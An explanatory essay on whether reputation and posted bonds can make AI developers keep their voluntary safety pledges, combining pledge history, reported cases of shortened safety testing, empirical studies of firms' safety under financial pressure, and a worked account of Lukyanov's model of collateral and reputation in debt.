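# Reputation and Posted Bonds as Backing for AI Developers' Safety Pledges

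## Safety pledges and what can stand behind them

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains AI models close to the limit of current technology. These models are general-purpose, so one system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long office tasks. That breadth also makes it hard to guarantee that the models are safe, since a system that helps a chemist may also help a poisoner. Much of what outsiders know about how developers will handle such dangers comes from safety pledges, which are developers' public promises about how they will train, test, secure or release their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some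 practices into law.

A developer gives up almost nothing by making a safety pledge, and the pledge protects people only if the developer would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The text of a voluntary pledge imposes no such loss, so something else must. Candidates include the developer's reputation and a bond, meaning money or assets that the developer sets aside in advance and loses if it breaks the pledge.

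### What a pledge says

The most detailed pledges are conditional. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes them in a primer as if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or even further development until certain protections are in place.

In the primer's main example, a model reaches the danger threshold when it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then release the model only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the training that teaches a model to refuse. Until the developer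 can meet both conditions, it should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing earlier, when tests first show a model getting close to the threshold.

Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgement, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices would try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but a good score doesn't establish that it could. A model that looks harmless in one test may also do much better with different prompts or extra tools. The developer usually runs the tests, holds most of the evidence and interprets the results, so outsiders rely heavily on the developer to find out whether it kept its pledge.

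### The pledges so far

The current series of promises began in July 2023, when seven American companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025.

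A safety framework is a company document that sets out danger thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues compared their terms. Meta's framework barred release of a model in its "high" risk tier and required development to stop at "critical". OpenAI's called for halting development at its own "critical" level until safeguards met a stated standard. Nvidia, a chip maker that also publishes models, required a detailed risk assessment for its top tier and approval by an independent committee, and gave its own AI ethics committee as an example, so a model in that tier can still be released if the committee agrees. Because the terms differ, a reader has to check each framework to learn what would count as a breach. Bengio and colleagues also found no standardised external audits, and they cite a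 study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

The US government has kept to the voluntary approach in 2026. In June it created a review window in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattack before launch, but without any power to block one, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Then, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

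- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above

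None of the four layers specifies a capability at which a company must hold a model back. The Accord is a promise about procedure, and the conditional promises remain in the companies' own frameworks. The Accord could still matter to those promises, because an outside auditor might produce evidence of a breach, which outsiders now lack.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the signatories agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work,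 so signing a contract with an auditor is enough to meet that part of the December deadline.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but for now it creates no new legal requirement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in it allowing that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The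 2026 promises are more specific than those of 2023 and come with dates, but a signatory that ignores them forfeits nothing under the Accord, so the only backing the Accord itself provides is the signatory's reputation.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a developer sincerely adopts the weapons pledge in January. In October its new model crosses the threshold, but the safeguards need four more months and a rival has just released a comparable product. If the developer holds the model back, it loses four months of revenue from the model and the customers who will not wait. The rival's release is an adverse shock, an event that suddenly makes the pledge more expensive to keep. The temptation, written G, is the gain from breaking the pledge at a given moment. In January G was close to zero because there was no dangerous model to release. Even if the January promise was honest, it is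 therefore weak evidence of what the company will do in October.

Lenders have long dealt with the same difficulty. Mann (1999), in *Verification Institutions in Financing Transactions*, distinguishes two kinds of statement borrowers make. A statement of fact, such as a claim that a building is soundly constructed, is already true or false, and the borrower is better placed than the lender to know which. A forecast, such as a promise to repay, concerns the borrower's future conduct, and neither side can yet know whether it will come true. Lending contracts therefore generally ignore the borrower's state of mind, so a borrower who misses a payment cannot stop a foreclosure by proving that they intended to pay when they signed.

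A safety pledge combines a forecast ("We will hold back a dangerous model") with a statement of fact ("This model is below the threshold"). The developer knows far more than anyone else about whether the statement of fact is true. A company under pressure can therefore interpret an ambiguous test result generously, declare the model safe and release it without formally breaking the pledge.

A company can also escape a safety pledge openly, by changing it. Because it wrote the framework, it can raise a threshold or soften a duty before it has a model that the original terms would constrain. Economists call this inability to bind one's own later choices limited commitment. Revision is routine. By early 2026 OpenAI's framework was in its second version, Google's in its third, and Anthropic's was numbered 2.2. Much of this revision may be healthy, since the science of testing for dangerous capabilities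 is young and early mistakes need correcting. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists the chance to experiment with thresholds and safeguards among the benefits of such pledges. But a pledge that a company can amend at will binds it only as long as it still agrees with the pledge. Any backing for a pledge has to address this, either by penalizing revisions or by letting someone else decide which changes are allowed.

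### Reputation, bonds and their neighbours

A developer's reputation consists of outsiders' beliefs about how likely it is to keep its word, and the future benefits that depend on those beliefs. A hospital may prefer to buy from a company it trusts. Researchers who care about safety choose employers partly by how much they trust them, and legislators who trust a company's promises may see less need for a statute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case at the signing of the Accord: "Safety is how trust is earned." A developer that breaks a pledge puts some of these benefits at risk, even if no court intervenes. Mann therefore classes reputation as a bond in a broad sense, an asset the promisor stands to lose. However, the loss is hard to predict because it depends on whether people notice the breach, whether they mind, and whether they have alternatives.

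A bond in the narrower sense is money or property that the developer places beyond its own reach when it makes the pledge. The terms name an event, the trigger, and the developer forfeits the bond if someone with the authority to decide finds that the trigger has occurred. The size of the bond is known from the first day, whereas nobody sets how much reputation a developer would lose.

On Mann's reasoning, the bond must be larger than the gain from breaking the promise divided by the chance that the breach is discovered. Suppose early release is worth $300 million to a developer and a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered. The bond would have to exceed $600 million, because the developer would expect to lose only half of it. The required amount depends on the developer's gain, not on the harm to other people, and nobody knows at signing how large that gain will become.

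Most of a bond's effect should come long before any dispute over forfeiture. Mann writes that in lending, the purpose is to influence the borrower between the loan and the due date, so that the borrower avoids a position where paying would be ruinous. Similarly, a bond should lead a developer to start work on safeguards early. If they are ready when the model crosses the threshold, the developer doesn't have to hold the model back and has hardly any temptation to break its pledge.

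Three other arrangements also put money at stake and are easy to confuse with a bond.

| Arrangement | When the developer parts with the money | What must happen first | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | When it makes the pledge | For forfeiture, someone establishes a breach | The developer |
| Fine | After a violation | An authority proves the violation and collects | The developer |
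| Liability | After harm | A victim shows harm and the developer's responsibility for it | The developer |
| Insurance | In regular premiums | For a payout, a loss that the policy covers | Mostly the insurer |

A fine requires a law, which a purely voluntary pledge lacks, and the authority has to collect the money from a company that may by then be contesting the case or out of funds. Liability depends on harm, so a developer that releases a model in clear breach of its pledge owes nothing if no harm results, and one that kept every promise may still have to compensate victims. Insurance helps victims get paid by shifting the loss to an insurer, but it can weaken the developer's incentive to be careful unless the insurer inspects its clients and charges the careless ones more.

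### Substitutes or complements

A landlord choosing a tenant faces a similar problem. She can ask for references from earlier landlords, which is reputation, and for a deposit, which is a bond. The two are substitutes if more of one lets her accept less of the other, as when good references persuade her to take a smaller deposit. They are complements if each makes the other work better. Suppose an independent scheme rules on every disputed deposit and future landlords can look up its rulings. A tenant who damages the kitchen then loses the deposit and also acquires a record. Because the next landlord can rely on that record more than on a polite letter, the deposit makes the reference more valuable.

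A pledge may need both reputation and a bond behind it even if neither makes the other work better. Suppose that the temptation G is 100, and that breaking the pledge would certainly come to light and would lose the developer 60 in reputation. Neither reputation nor a bond of 50 is enough alone, but together they come to 110, and the pledge holds. The two are still substitutes, because a larger reputational loss would reduce the bond needed. If that loss were 80, a bond of a little over 20 would be enough. They would be complements if the bond increased the reputational loss, for instance from 60 to 75, because forfeiture is a public finding that the company cannot pass off as a quarrel over wording. The bond might instead reduce the loss below 60, if outsiders saw it as a price the developer had duly paid and thought less badly of the breach.

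## How strong the temptation to break a pledge is, and when it peaks

A developer that cares only about gain will keep its safety pledge when

q(L + B) ≥ G.

Here G is the temptation, L is the value of the reputation the developer would lose, B is the bond, and q is the chance that someone establishes the breach. The left side is the loss the developer should expect from breaking the pledge. Economists call a party a strategic type if it breaks a promise whenever it gains from doing so, and an honest type if it never breaks a promise by choice. Outsiders usually can't tell which type a developer is, so the backing has to be strong enough to deter a strategic one. Mann's rule for the size of a bond, G divided by q, is the special case in which the developer has no reputation to lose.

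In a calm quarter, a hypothetical developer would gain $1 billion by breaking its pledge and would lose $3 billion in reputation if someone established the breach. If the probability of that is q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × $3 billion = $2.4 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the pledge holds without a bond. Then an adverse shock raises the gain to $5 billion and reduces the reputation at stake to $2 billion. The expected loss falls to $1.6 billion, which is less than the gain, so reputation alone no longer deters a breach.

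| Backing | Expected loss in the calm quarter (G = 1) | Expected loss after the shock (G = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A bond of 3 alone | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.0 |

After the shock, reputation and the bond together fall short by 1, and the developer breaks its pledge. Rearranging the test gives the bond that would have been enough, B ≥ G/q − L. Without a reputation, the developer would need a bond of 5/0.8 = 6.25, and with a reputation worth 2, it would need 4.25. Based on the calm quarter's figures, it would have seemed to need no bond.

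In this simple test, each billion of reputation replaces a billion of bond, unless posting the bond itself increases L or q. Better detection strengthens both kinds of backing because q multiplies both. If an auditor could raise q from 0.8 to 1, the combined loss after the shock would be 5.0, just enough to sustain the pledge without a larger bond.

Using a single q is a simplification, because outsiders may stop trusting a developer on much weaker evidence than an arbiter would need to declare a bond forfeit. If r is the chance that outsiders come to believe there was a breach, the expected loss is rL + qB, and r will often be larger than q. For example, a developer might lose customers over a newspaper story but still get its bond back.

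### Shocks that raise G and shocks that shrink L

A rival's release mainly raises G. In an Effective Altruism Forum post proposing an industry self-regulator, Mark argues that a developer that holds a model back may lose sales, customers, and the investors who would pay for its next model's computing power. Losing the investors could matter most, because if they move their money to the rival, the developer could lose its place among the leading companies after a delay of a few months.

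A funding squeeze increases the temptation mainly by lowering L, because a good reputation pays off over many years and a company that may not survive can expect fewer of them. Suppose trust is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, and the developer values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, to allow for impatience and the risk of going out of business. Its reputation is then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) billion dollars. At δ = 0.75 this is $3 billion, the figure for the calm quarter. If a squeeze lowers δ to two-thirds, it falls to $2 billion, so the developer has a third less to lose even though customers and recruits think as highly of it as before.

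The squeeze may also raise G, since early revenue is worth more to a company that is short of cash. A bond holds up better than reputation because the developer has already handed over the money, but it can still become less effective. If the developer would get the money back only after several years, a lower δ makes the refund worth less today, and the owners of a company close to failure may not care about a refund that would go to its creditors.

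Government pressure can raise G and lower L. If a defence ministry wants a model before its safeguards are ready and threatens to cancel the developer's contracts, G includes the value of the contracts the developer would save by breaking its pledge. L may fall because many people will forgive a company that gave way to its government, and some will approve. A rival's release can also reduce L if people see little point in holding back a model once a comparable one is on sale. Some pledges include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its promise if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards.

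### Booms and slumps

Good times can also make a promise hard to keep. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models this in a cartel, whose members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement to keep prices high. The firms keep prices up only because cheating would start a price war. If there are N equal firms, one that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period and earns about N times its usual profit, so it gains about N − 1 times that profit by cheating. It then loses its share of all future cartel profits. Demand varies at random from one period to the next, so a boom today doesn't change the size of that loss.

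Suppose two firms in a cartel each have future profits worth 15 at stake. In an ordinary period each earns 10 and could gain another 10 by cheating, so the cartel holds. In a boom both figures would rise to 20, and the cartel would fail. The firms foresee this and lower their prices in booms, so that there is less to gain by cheating. As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both at times of high demand. The equivalent for AI would be a safety pledge that requires less of the developer when a release is most profitable. Such a pledge would be easier to keep, but it would protect the public least when the pressure to release was greatest.

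The prediction depends on the assumption that a boom today has no bearing on demand tomorrow. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) studies demand that moves in cycles. The gain from cheating was again greatest in booms, but collusion was hardest in recessions because firms then had less profit to lose from a price war. For a safety pledge, this means G can peak well before the pledge is most likely to fail. A particularly dangerous time would be late in an investment boom, when a release is still very profitable but the developer's prospects are getting worse.

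Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less credible. But debt may make the promise more credible if the firm's assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. For example, owners have less reason to cheat their customers, close the business and sell everything if the proceeds would go to lenders.

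### Evidence from firms under financial strain

Airline accidents are hard to hide, which makes them a useful measure of safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accident rates a year later. An operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate for 1981–86, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

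This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have good managers, who deliver both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, with no clear effect on accidents among the largest. Rose suggested that the largest might have easier access to money, or that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, might supervise them more tightly. Like large airlines, the leading AI developers can raise money, but they face nothing like the agency's inspections, so it is hard to know which group they would resemble.

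*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries at a given workplace rose the next year by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries did not rise before the debt did, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

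To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- a tax holiday in 2004 that let firms bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%
- the credit crunch of 2007–08, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due at that time
- large swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses

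All three comparisons found effects in the same direction, and the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by between 8.4% and 11.9%. Each comparison has weaknesses. In the credit crunch, injury trends at the two groups of firms already differed before the shock, and the oil comparison covered only 150 exposed workplaces at 19 firms. But separate flaws are unlikely to have produced the same result three times. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that safety spending is especially vulnerable to cuts because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Testing an AI model for rare but catastrophic failures may be vulnerable for the same reasons.

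Financial strain also affects ordinary service quality. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) examined mishandled baggage and punctuality at airlines, allowing for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress, but bankruptcy had a different effect. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, a study of 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, links higher profits to fewer accidents beyond the United States.

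Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines firms that broke the conditions of their loans (covenants) and attributes worse workplace safety to the cost-cutting that creditors then demanded. A developer that borrowed heavily to fund a bond could face the same demands.

Some evidence suggests that the temptation to cut corners on safety can also rise in good times. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could control. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules. Higher prices gave mines more money to spend on safety, but they also made it more expensive to stop work for training or slow production, and this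 second effect was larger.

Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of cash by studying mines whose parent companies also mined other metals. When the price of a sister mine's metal rose, the parent company had more cash to share out, but the first mine had no new reason to hurry, and its injury rate fell. Lack of money and the prospect of extra sales can therefore each harm safety, which largely reconciles the mining results with those of Rose and of Cohn and Wardlaw. This implies that generous investors do not remove an AI developer's temptation to break a pledge if demand for its next model is also rising sharply.

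Madsen's study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 also gave a contrary result, according to a summary by Brigham Young University. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% deviation from an airline's profitability goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If this is right, the risk is highest close to the target, where a small saving on safety may decide whether the company reaches it. Charles and colleagues cite a similar finding by Caskey and Ozel, that pressure to meet earnings expectations leads to more injuries. An AI developer might feel this kind of pressure shortly before a planned launch or a funding round.

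Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw give this result little weight, partly because the sample was small and partly because a firm can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without violating any rule. Similarly, an AI developer that pledges only to test each model can cut testing from months to days without breaking its pledge.

### AI developers under competitive pressure

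In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a cut of about this size at OpenAI, from months of safety testing to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester calling the change "reckless". The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the tests as less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The accounts link the change to OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI.

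Several outlets carried the story, but they all relied on the same newspaper report, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The accounts of eight insiders are good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since automated tests or greater experience could also have saved time. The story also does not establish that OpenAI broke a pledge. It may have reduced trust in the company, but no careful arbiter would order a bond forfeited on the word of eight anonymous people.

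Later disputes concern tests or safeguards that developers allegedly left out, not tests they shortened. Writing for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies, Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The clearest involves xAI, which in August 2025 published a framework that barred release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

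The cases from February 2026 are more open to argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

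Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had also run more. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on an entirely new model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was released a week later.

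Gallagher writes as a campaigner, but readers can check the scores and the companies' replies separately from her conclusions. The cases lack the kind of comparison that makes the mining study persuasive. Competition was intense throughout, so they don't show what the same companies would have done without it.

More direct evidence of temptation comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that version, a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky was in a position to know, but was also explaining why the company had loosened its pledge in February 2026,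 and so had a reason to emphasise the pressure. Such pressure can also reduce q, because a breach is much harder for outsiders to establish when a developer has persuaded itself that its model is below the threshold.

The law adds little to what a developer would lose by breaking a pledge. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the worked example, the developer's backing was short by 1, and the maximum fine would add only 0.001 to the expected loss, even if it were certain to be imposed.

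## A debt model in which reputation and collateral each fail alone

The test q(L + B) ≥ G treats L, the value of a reputation, as fixed. In practice, L depends on what outsiders infer from a kept promise, which depends on how tempting the promise was to break. If a bond is large enough to deter everyone, outsiders learn nothing about character from a kept promise, since a strategic type would have kept it too.

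Lukyanov (2023), in *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults*, studies this interaction in a model of debt. The borrower can pledge collateral, which works much like a bond because she loses it if she defaults, and she can also build a reputation for honesty. Lukyanov argues that a borrower who could not get a worthwhile loan with either one alone can still borrow by using both. The account of how repayment builds a reputation is convincing, but the claim that reputation fails on its own is less secure because it depends on a questionable choice among several possible outcomes.

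### The borrower, the lenders and the asset

The model has three dates, 0, 1 and 2. The borrower earns an income y at date 1 and again at date 2, but nothing at date 0, when she would most like to spend. She values a dollar that arrives one date later at β dollars now, where β, the discount factor, is below 1. If β = 0.5, she would promise up to two dollars at the next date for one dollar now. Lenders are patient and would accept one dollar back, so a loan she is certain to repay benefits her and costs them nothing.

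She also owns an asset that pays no rent or dividend. Its price at date 0 is p0, and the next price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice the current one, so on average the price stays the same. She can sell the asset or pledge it for a loan.

The borrower receives an amount b now and promises to repay R at the next date. Each lender makes only one loan, and competition among lenders means they just break even on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender takes any asset she pledged. Later lenders see the default and refuse to lend to her.

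An honest borrower would suffer an infinite loss from defaulting, so she always repays. Lenders can't tell her from a strategic borrower. They start with a prior probability π0 that the borrower is honest and revise it to π1 after seeing what she does at date 1.

In the running example, β = 0.5, y = 1, p0 = 1 and π0 = 0.4, so lenders think the borrower is somewhat more likely to be strategic than honest. The figures follow from Lukyanov's formulas.

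### Collateral without reputation

Suppose first that everyone knows the borrower is strategic. She will repay a debt of R only if the asset she would recover is worth at least R. If its price is lower, she lets the lender have it. With p0 = 1, the next price lies between 0 and 2, so she defaults with probability R/2, and the asset is then worth R/2 on average. To break even, the lender advances

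b = (1 − R/2)R + (R/2)(R/2) = R − R²/4.

If the borrower promises to repay 1, she receives 0.75 today. She also keeps any amount by which the asset's price exceeds 1. That amount averages 0.25 at the next date, which is worth 0.125 to her today, so the deal is worth 0.875 to her. If she promises 2, the highest price the asset could reach, she receives 1 today and keeps no chance of profit. The second deal is better for her because lenders pay full value for the asset's future, while she values it at half.

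She therefore promises so much that she is certain to default. She gets 1 and the lender ends up with the asset, just as if she had sold it at date 0. The same holds for any β below 1, so collateral alone never gives her a reason to keep a promise.

This failure depends on the asset being worth no more to the borrower than to the lender. In an extension, Lukyanov supposes that the asset also brings its owner a private income x at each date, which a lender who seized the asset could not collect. A known strategic borrower can then credibly promise to repay. Even if the price fell to zero at date 1, the asset would still bring her x at that date, and she could borrow another x against the income due at date 2. She will therefore repay a debt of 2x whatever the price. If the asset's price is low enough relative to x, she prefers this safe loan to a sale. So collateral can work alone when the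 borrower would lose something the lender doesn't gain.

### Reputation without collateral

Now suppose the borrower has no asset but lenders think she may be honest. A strategic borrower will certainly default on the last loan, from date 1 to date 2, because she has no later loan to lose. Lenders therefore advance only π1, the probability they assign at date 1 to her being honest, for each dollar promised. An honest borrower will repay the dollar, which costs her β in date-1 terms, so she borrows only if π1 ≥ β. If π1 is still 0.4 and β is 0.5, she would decline the loan because she would get 0.4 for a promise that costs her 0.5.

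She would be better off if she could commit at date 0 to taking that overpriced second loan anyway, because the commitment would give a strategic borrower a reason to repay the first one. Suppose the first loan requires a repayment of 0.4. At date 1 a strategic borrower would be willing to repay it, because she could immediately borrow 0.4 again and default on the new loan. Both types would repay the first loan, so lenders would advance the full 0.4 at date 0.

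The honest borrower would then spend 0.4 at date 0, roll the debt over at date 1 while spending her income of 1, and hand over her whole income at date 2. In date-0 terms, this is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Without borrowing, her two incomes are worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In general, borrowing this way is worth (π0 + β)y, compared with β(1 + β)y without borrowing, so commitment would make borrowing worthwhile whenever π0 is above β².

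Without commitment, the plan fails. At date 1 the honest borrower would rather repay the 0.4 from her income and stop borrowing. A strategic borrower then expects no new loan and defaults on the first. Lenders foresee this at date 0 and advance only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for a promise of 0.4. Keeping that promise would cost an honest borrower 0.2, so she does not borrow.

Lukyanov concludes that reputation supports no borrowing whenever π0 is below β. The cause is the honest borrower's limited commitment. She would never default, but she can't bind herself to the later contract that would have kept a strategic borrower from defaulting.

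Above β, reputation supports loans, and the borrower's income path affects when her behaviour reveals whether she is honest or strategic. If her income is growing and her reputation is only moderately good, both types repay at date 1 and the strategic type defaults at date 2. If her reputation is very good or her income is flat, the honest borrower prefers a larger first loan on which a strategic borrower would default at once.

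### How a fall in the asset's price reveals honesty

Now give the borrower both the asset and a prior of 0.4. At date 0 she pledges the asset and promises to repay R1 = 2. At date 1 a strategic borrower compares the debt with what repayment would bring her. She would recover the asset, worth p1, which she would then sell. She could also borrow π1y on her reputation and default on that loan at date 2. She repays if

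p1 + π1y ≥ R1.

This is the test q(L + B) ≥ G with q = 1. The asset corresponds to the bond B, the next loan to the value of the reputation L, and the debt to the temptation G. But L is no longer fixed, because π1 depends on how many strategic borrowers the lenders expect to repay at that price.

Suppose the price falls to 0.6. A strategic borrower who repaid 2 would get at most 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 in return, even if repaying fully convinced lenders that she was honest. She therefore defaults. Every strategic borrower would do the same, so anyone who repays must be honest, and lenders then offer the honest borrower an interest-free loan of 1.

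At a price of 1.25, strategic borrowers default 78% of the time. If they all defaulted, repayment would prove honesty and bring 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, more than the 2 owed, so they would all want to repay. But if they all repaid, lenders would learn nothing, would still think honesty only 40% likely, and would make no new loan, so repayment would bring only 1.25. At a 78% default rate, repayment raises the probability of honesty to 0.75, and the next loan is 0.75. Repaying then costs 2 and brings 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, which leaves a strategic borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting.

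| Price at date 1, with R1 = 2 | Chance that a strategic borrower defaults | Probability of honesty after repayment | New loan for a promise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5, though lenders sometimes refuse |

The refusals in the last row keep the strategic borrower indifferent. An honest borrower won't take a new loan unless lenders think the borrower is at least 50% likely to be honest, so the loan can't shrink any further as the price rises. Instead, the chance of getting the loan falls, reaching one half at a price of 1.75.

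For any promised repayment R1, the strategic type always defaults when the price is below R1 − y, sometimes defaults when it is between R1 − y and R1, and always repays when it is above R1. Above R1, the asset is worth more than the debt, so both types repay to recover it and lenders learn nothing about the borrower's type. In the running example, the price cannot rise above 2, so it never reaches this range. If the borrower had promised only 1, the price would be in this range half the time.

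Repayment therefore reveals most about a borrower when the collateral is worth least relative to the debt. An honest borrower who pays 2 to recover an asset worth 0.6 takes a heavy loss, but she gives lenders evidence of her honesty that she could not have given if the asset were worth 1.9. Lukyanov loosely compares this to dissidents who stay in an increasingly repressive country when they could conform or leave. By risking prison, they can show that they mean what they say.

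In Lukyanov's model, an honest borrower who has repaid in bad times borrows again and is rewarded with better terms. Lukyanov contrasts this with *Leverage Dynamics and Credit Quality* (Ordoñez, Perez-Reyna and Yogo, 2019), in which good borrowers distinguish themselves from bad ones by paying down their debt.

### How much reputation the borrower needs

At date 0, lenders know how each type will behave at every price. They break even by lending 1.45 against a promise of 2 secured on the asset. The honest borrower values this arrangement, including the later loan, at 1.86. She would have 1.75 if she sold the asset for 1 and never borrowed, so she pledges the asset.

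Theorem 4.3 gives a prior above which an honest borrower will do this. Write r for p0/y, the asset's price relative to her income. The threshold is the larger of two expressions:

A = 1 − (1 − β)(r + β/2)

C = [4(1 − β)r(r − 2) + 4(1 + β²) − β(3 + β²)]/(5 − β).

If π0 is at least A, her best promise is 2y, the largest she could be sure of keeping. Even if the asset became worthless, she could pay y from her income and y from a new loan. If π0 is also at least C, a loan with that promise is worth more to her than selling the asset.

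The published version of C contains a sign error: it subtracts 4(1 + β²) and adds β(3 + β²). The signs given here follow from the value of borrowing that Lukyanov derives in the appendix, compared with the value of selling. The correction makes no difference when the asset is worth one period's income (r = 1), because A is then the larger expression in both of these cases:

| Discount factor β | Threshold without the asset | A | C, corrected | Threshold with the asset |
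|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.306 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.832 | 0.855 |

A borrower with β = 0.5 and a prior of 0.4 falls between the two thresholds. On Lukyanov's account, she would get no worthwhile loan on reputation alone, and with only the asset she would in effect sell it, but with both she borrows. The effect is smaller for a patient borrower because she gains less from borrowing. At β = 0.9, only priors between 0.855 and 0.9 fall in the gap.

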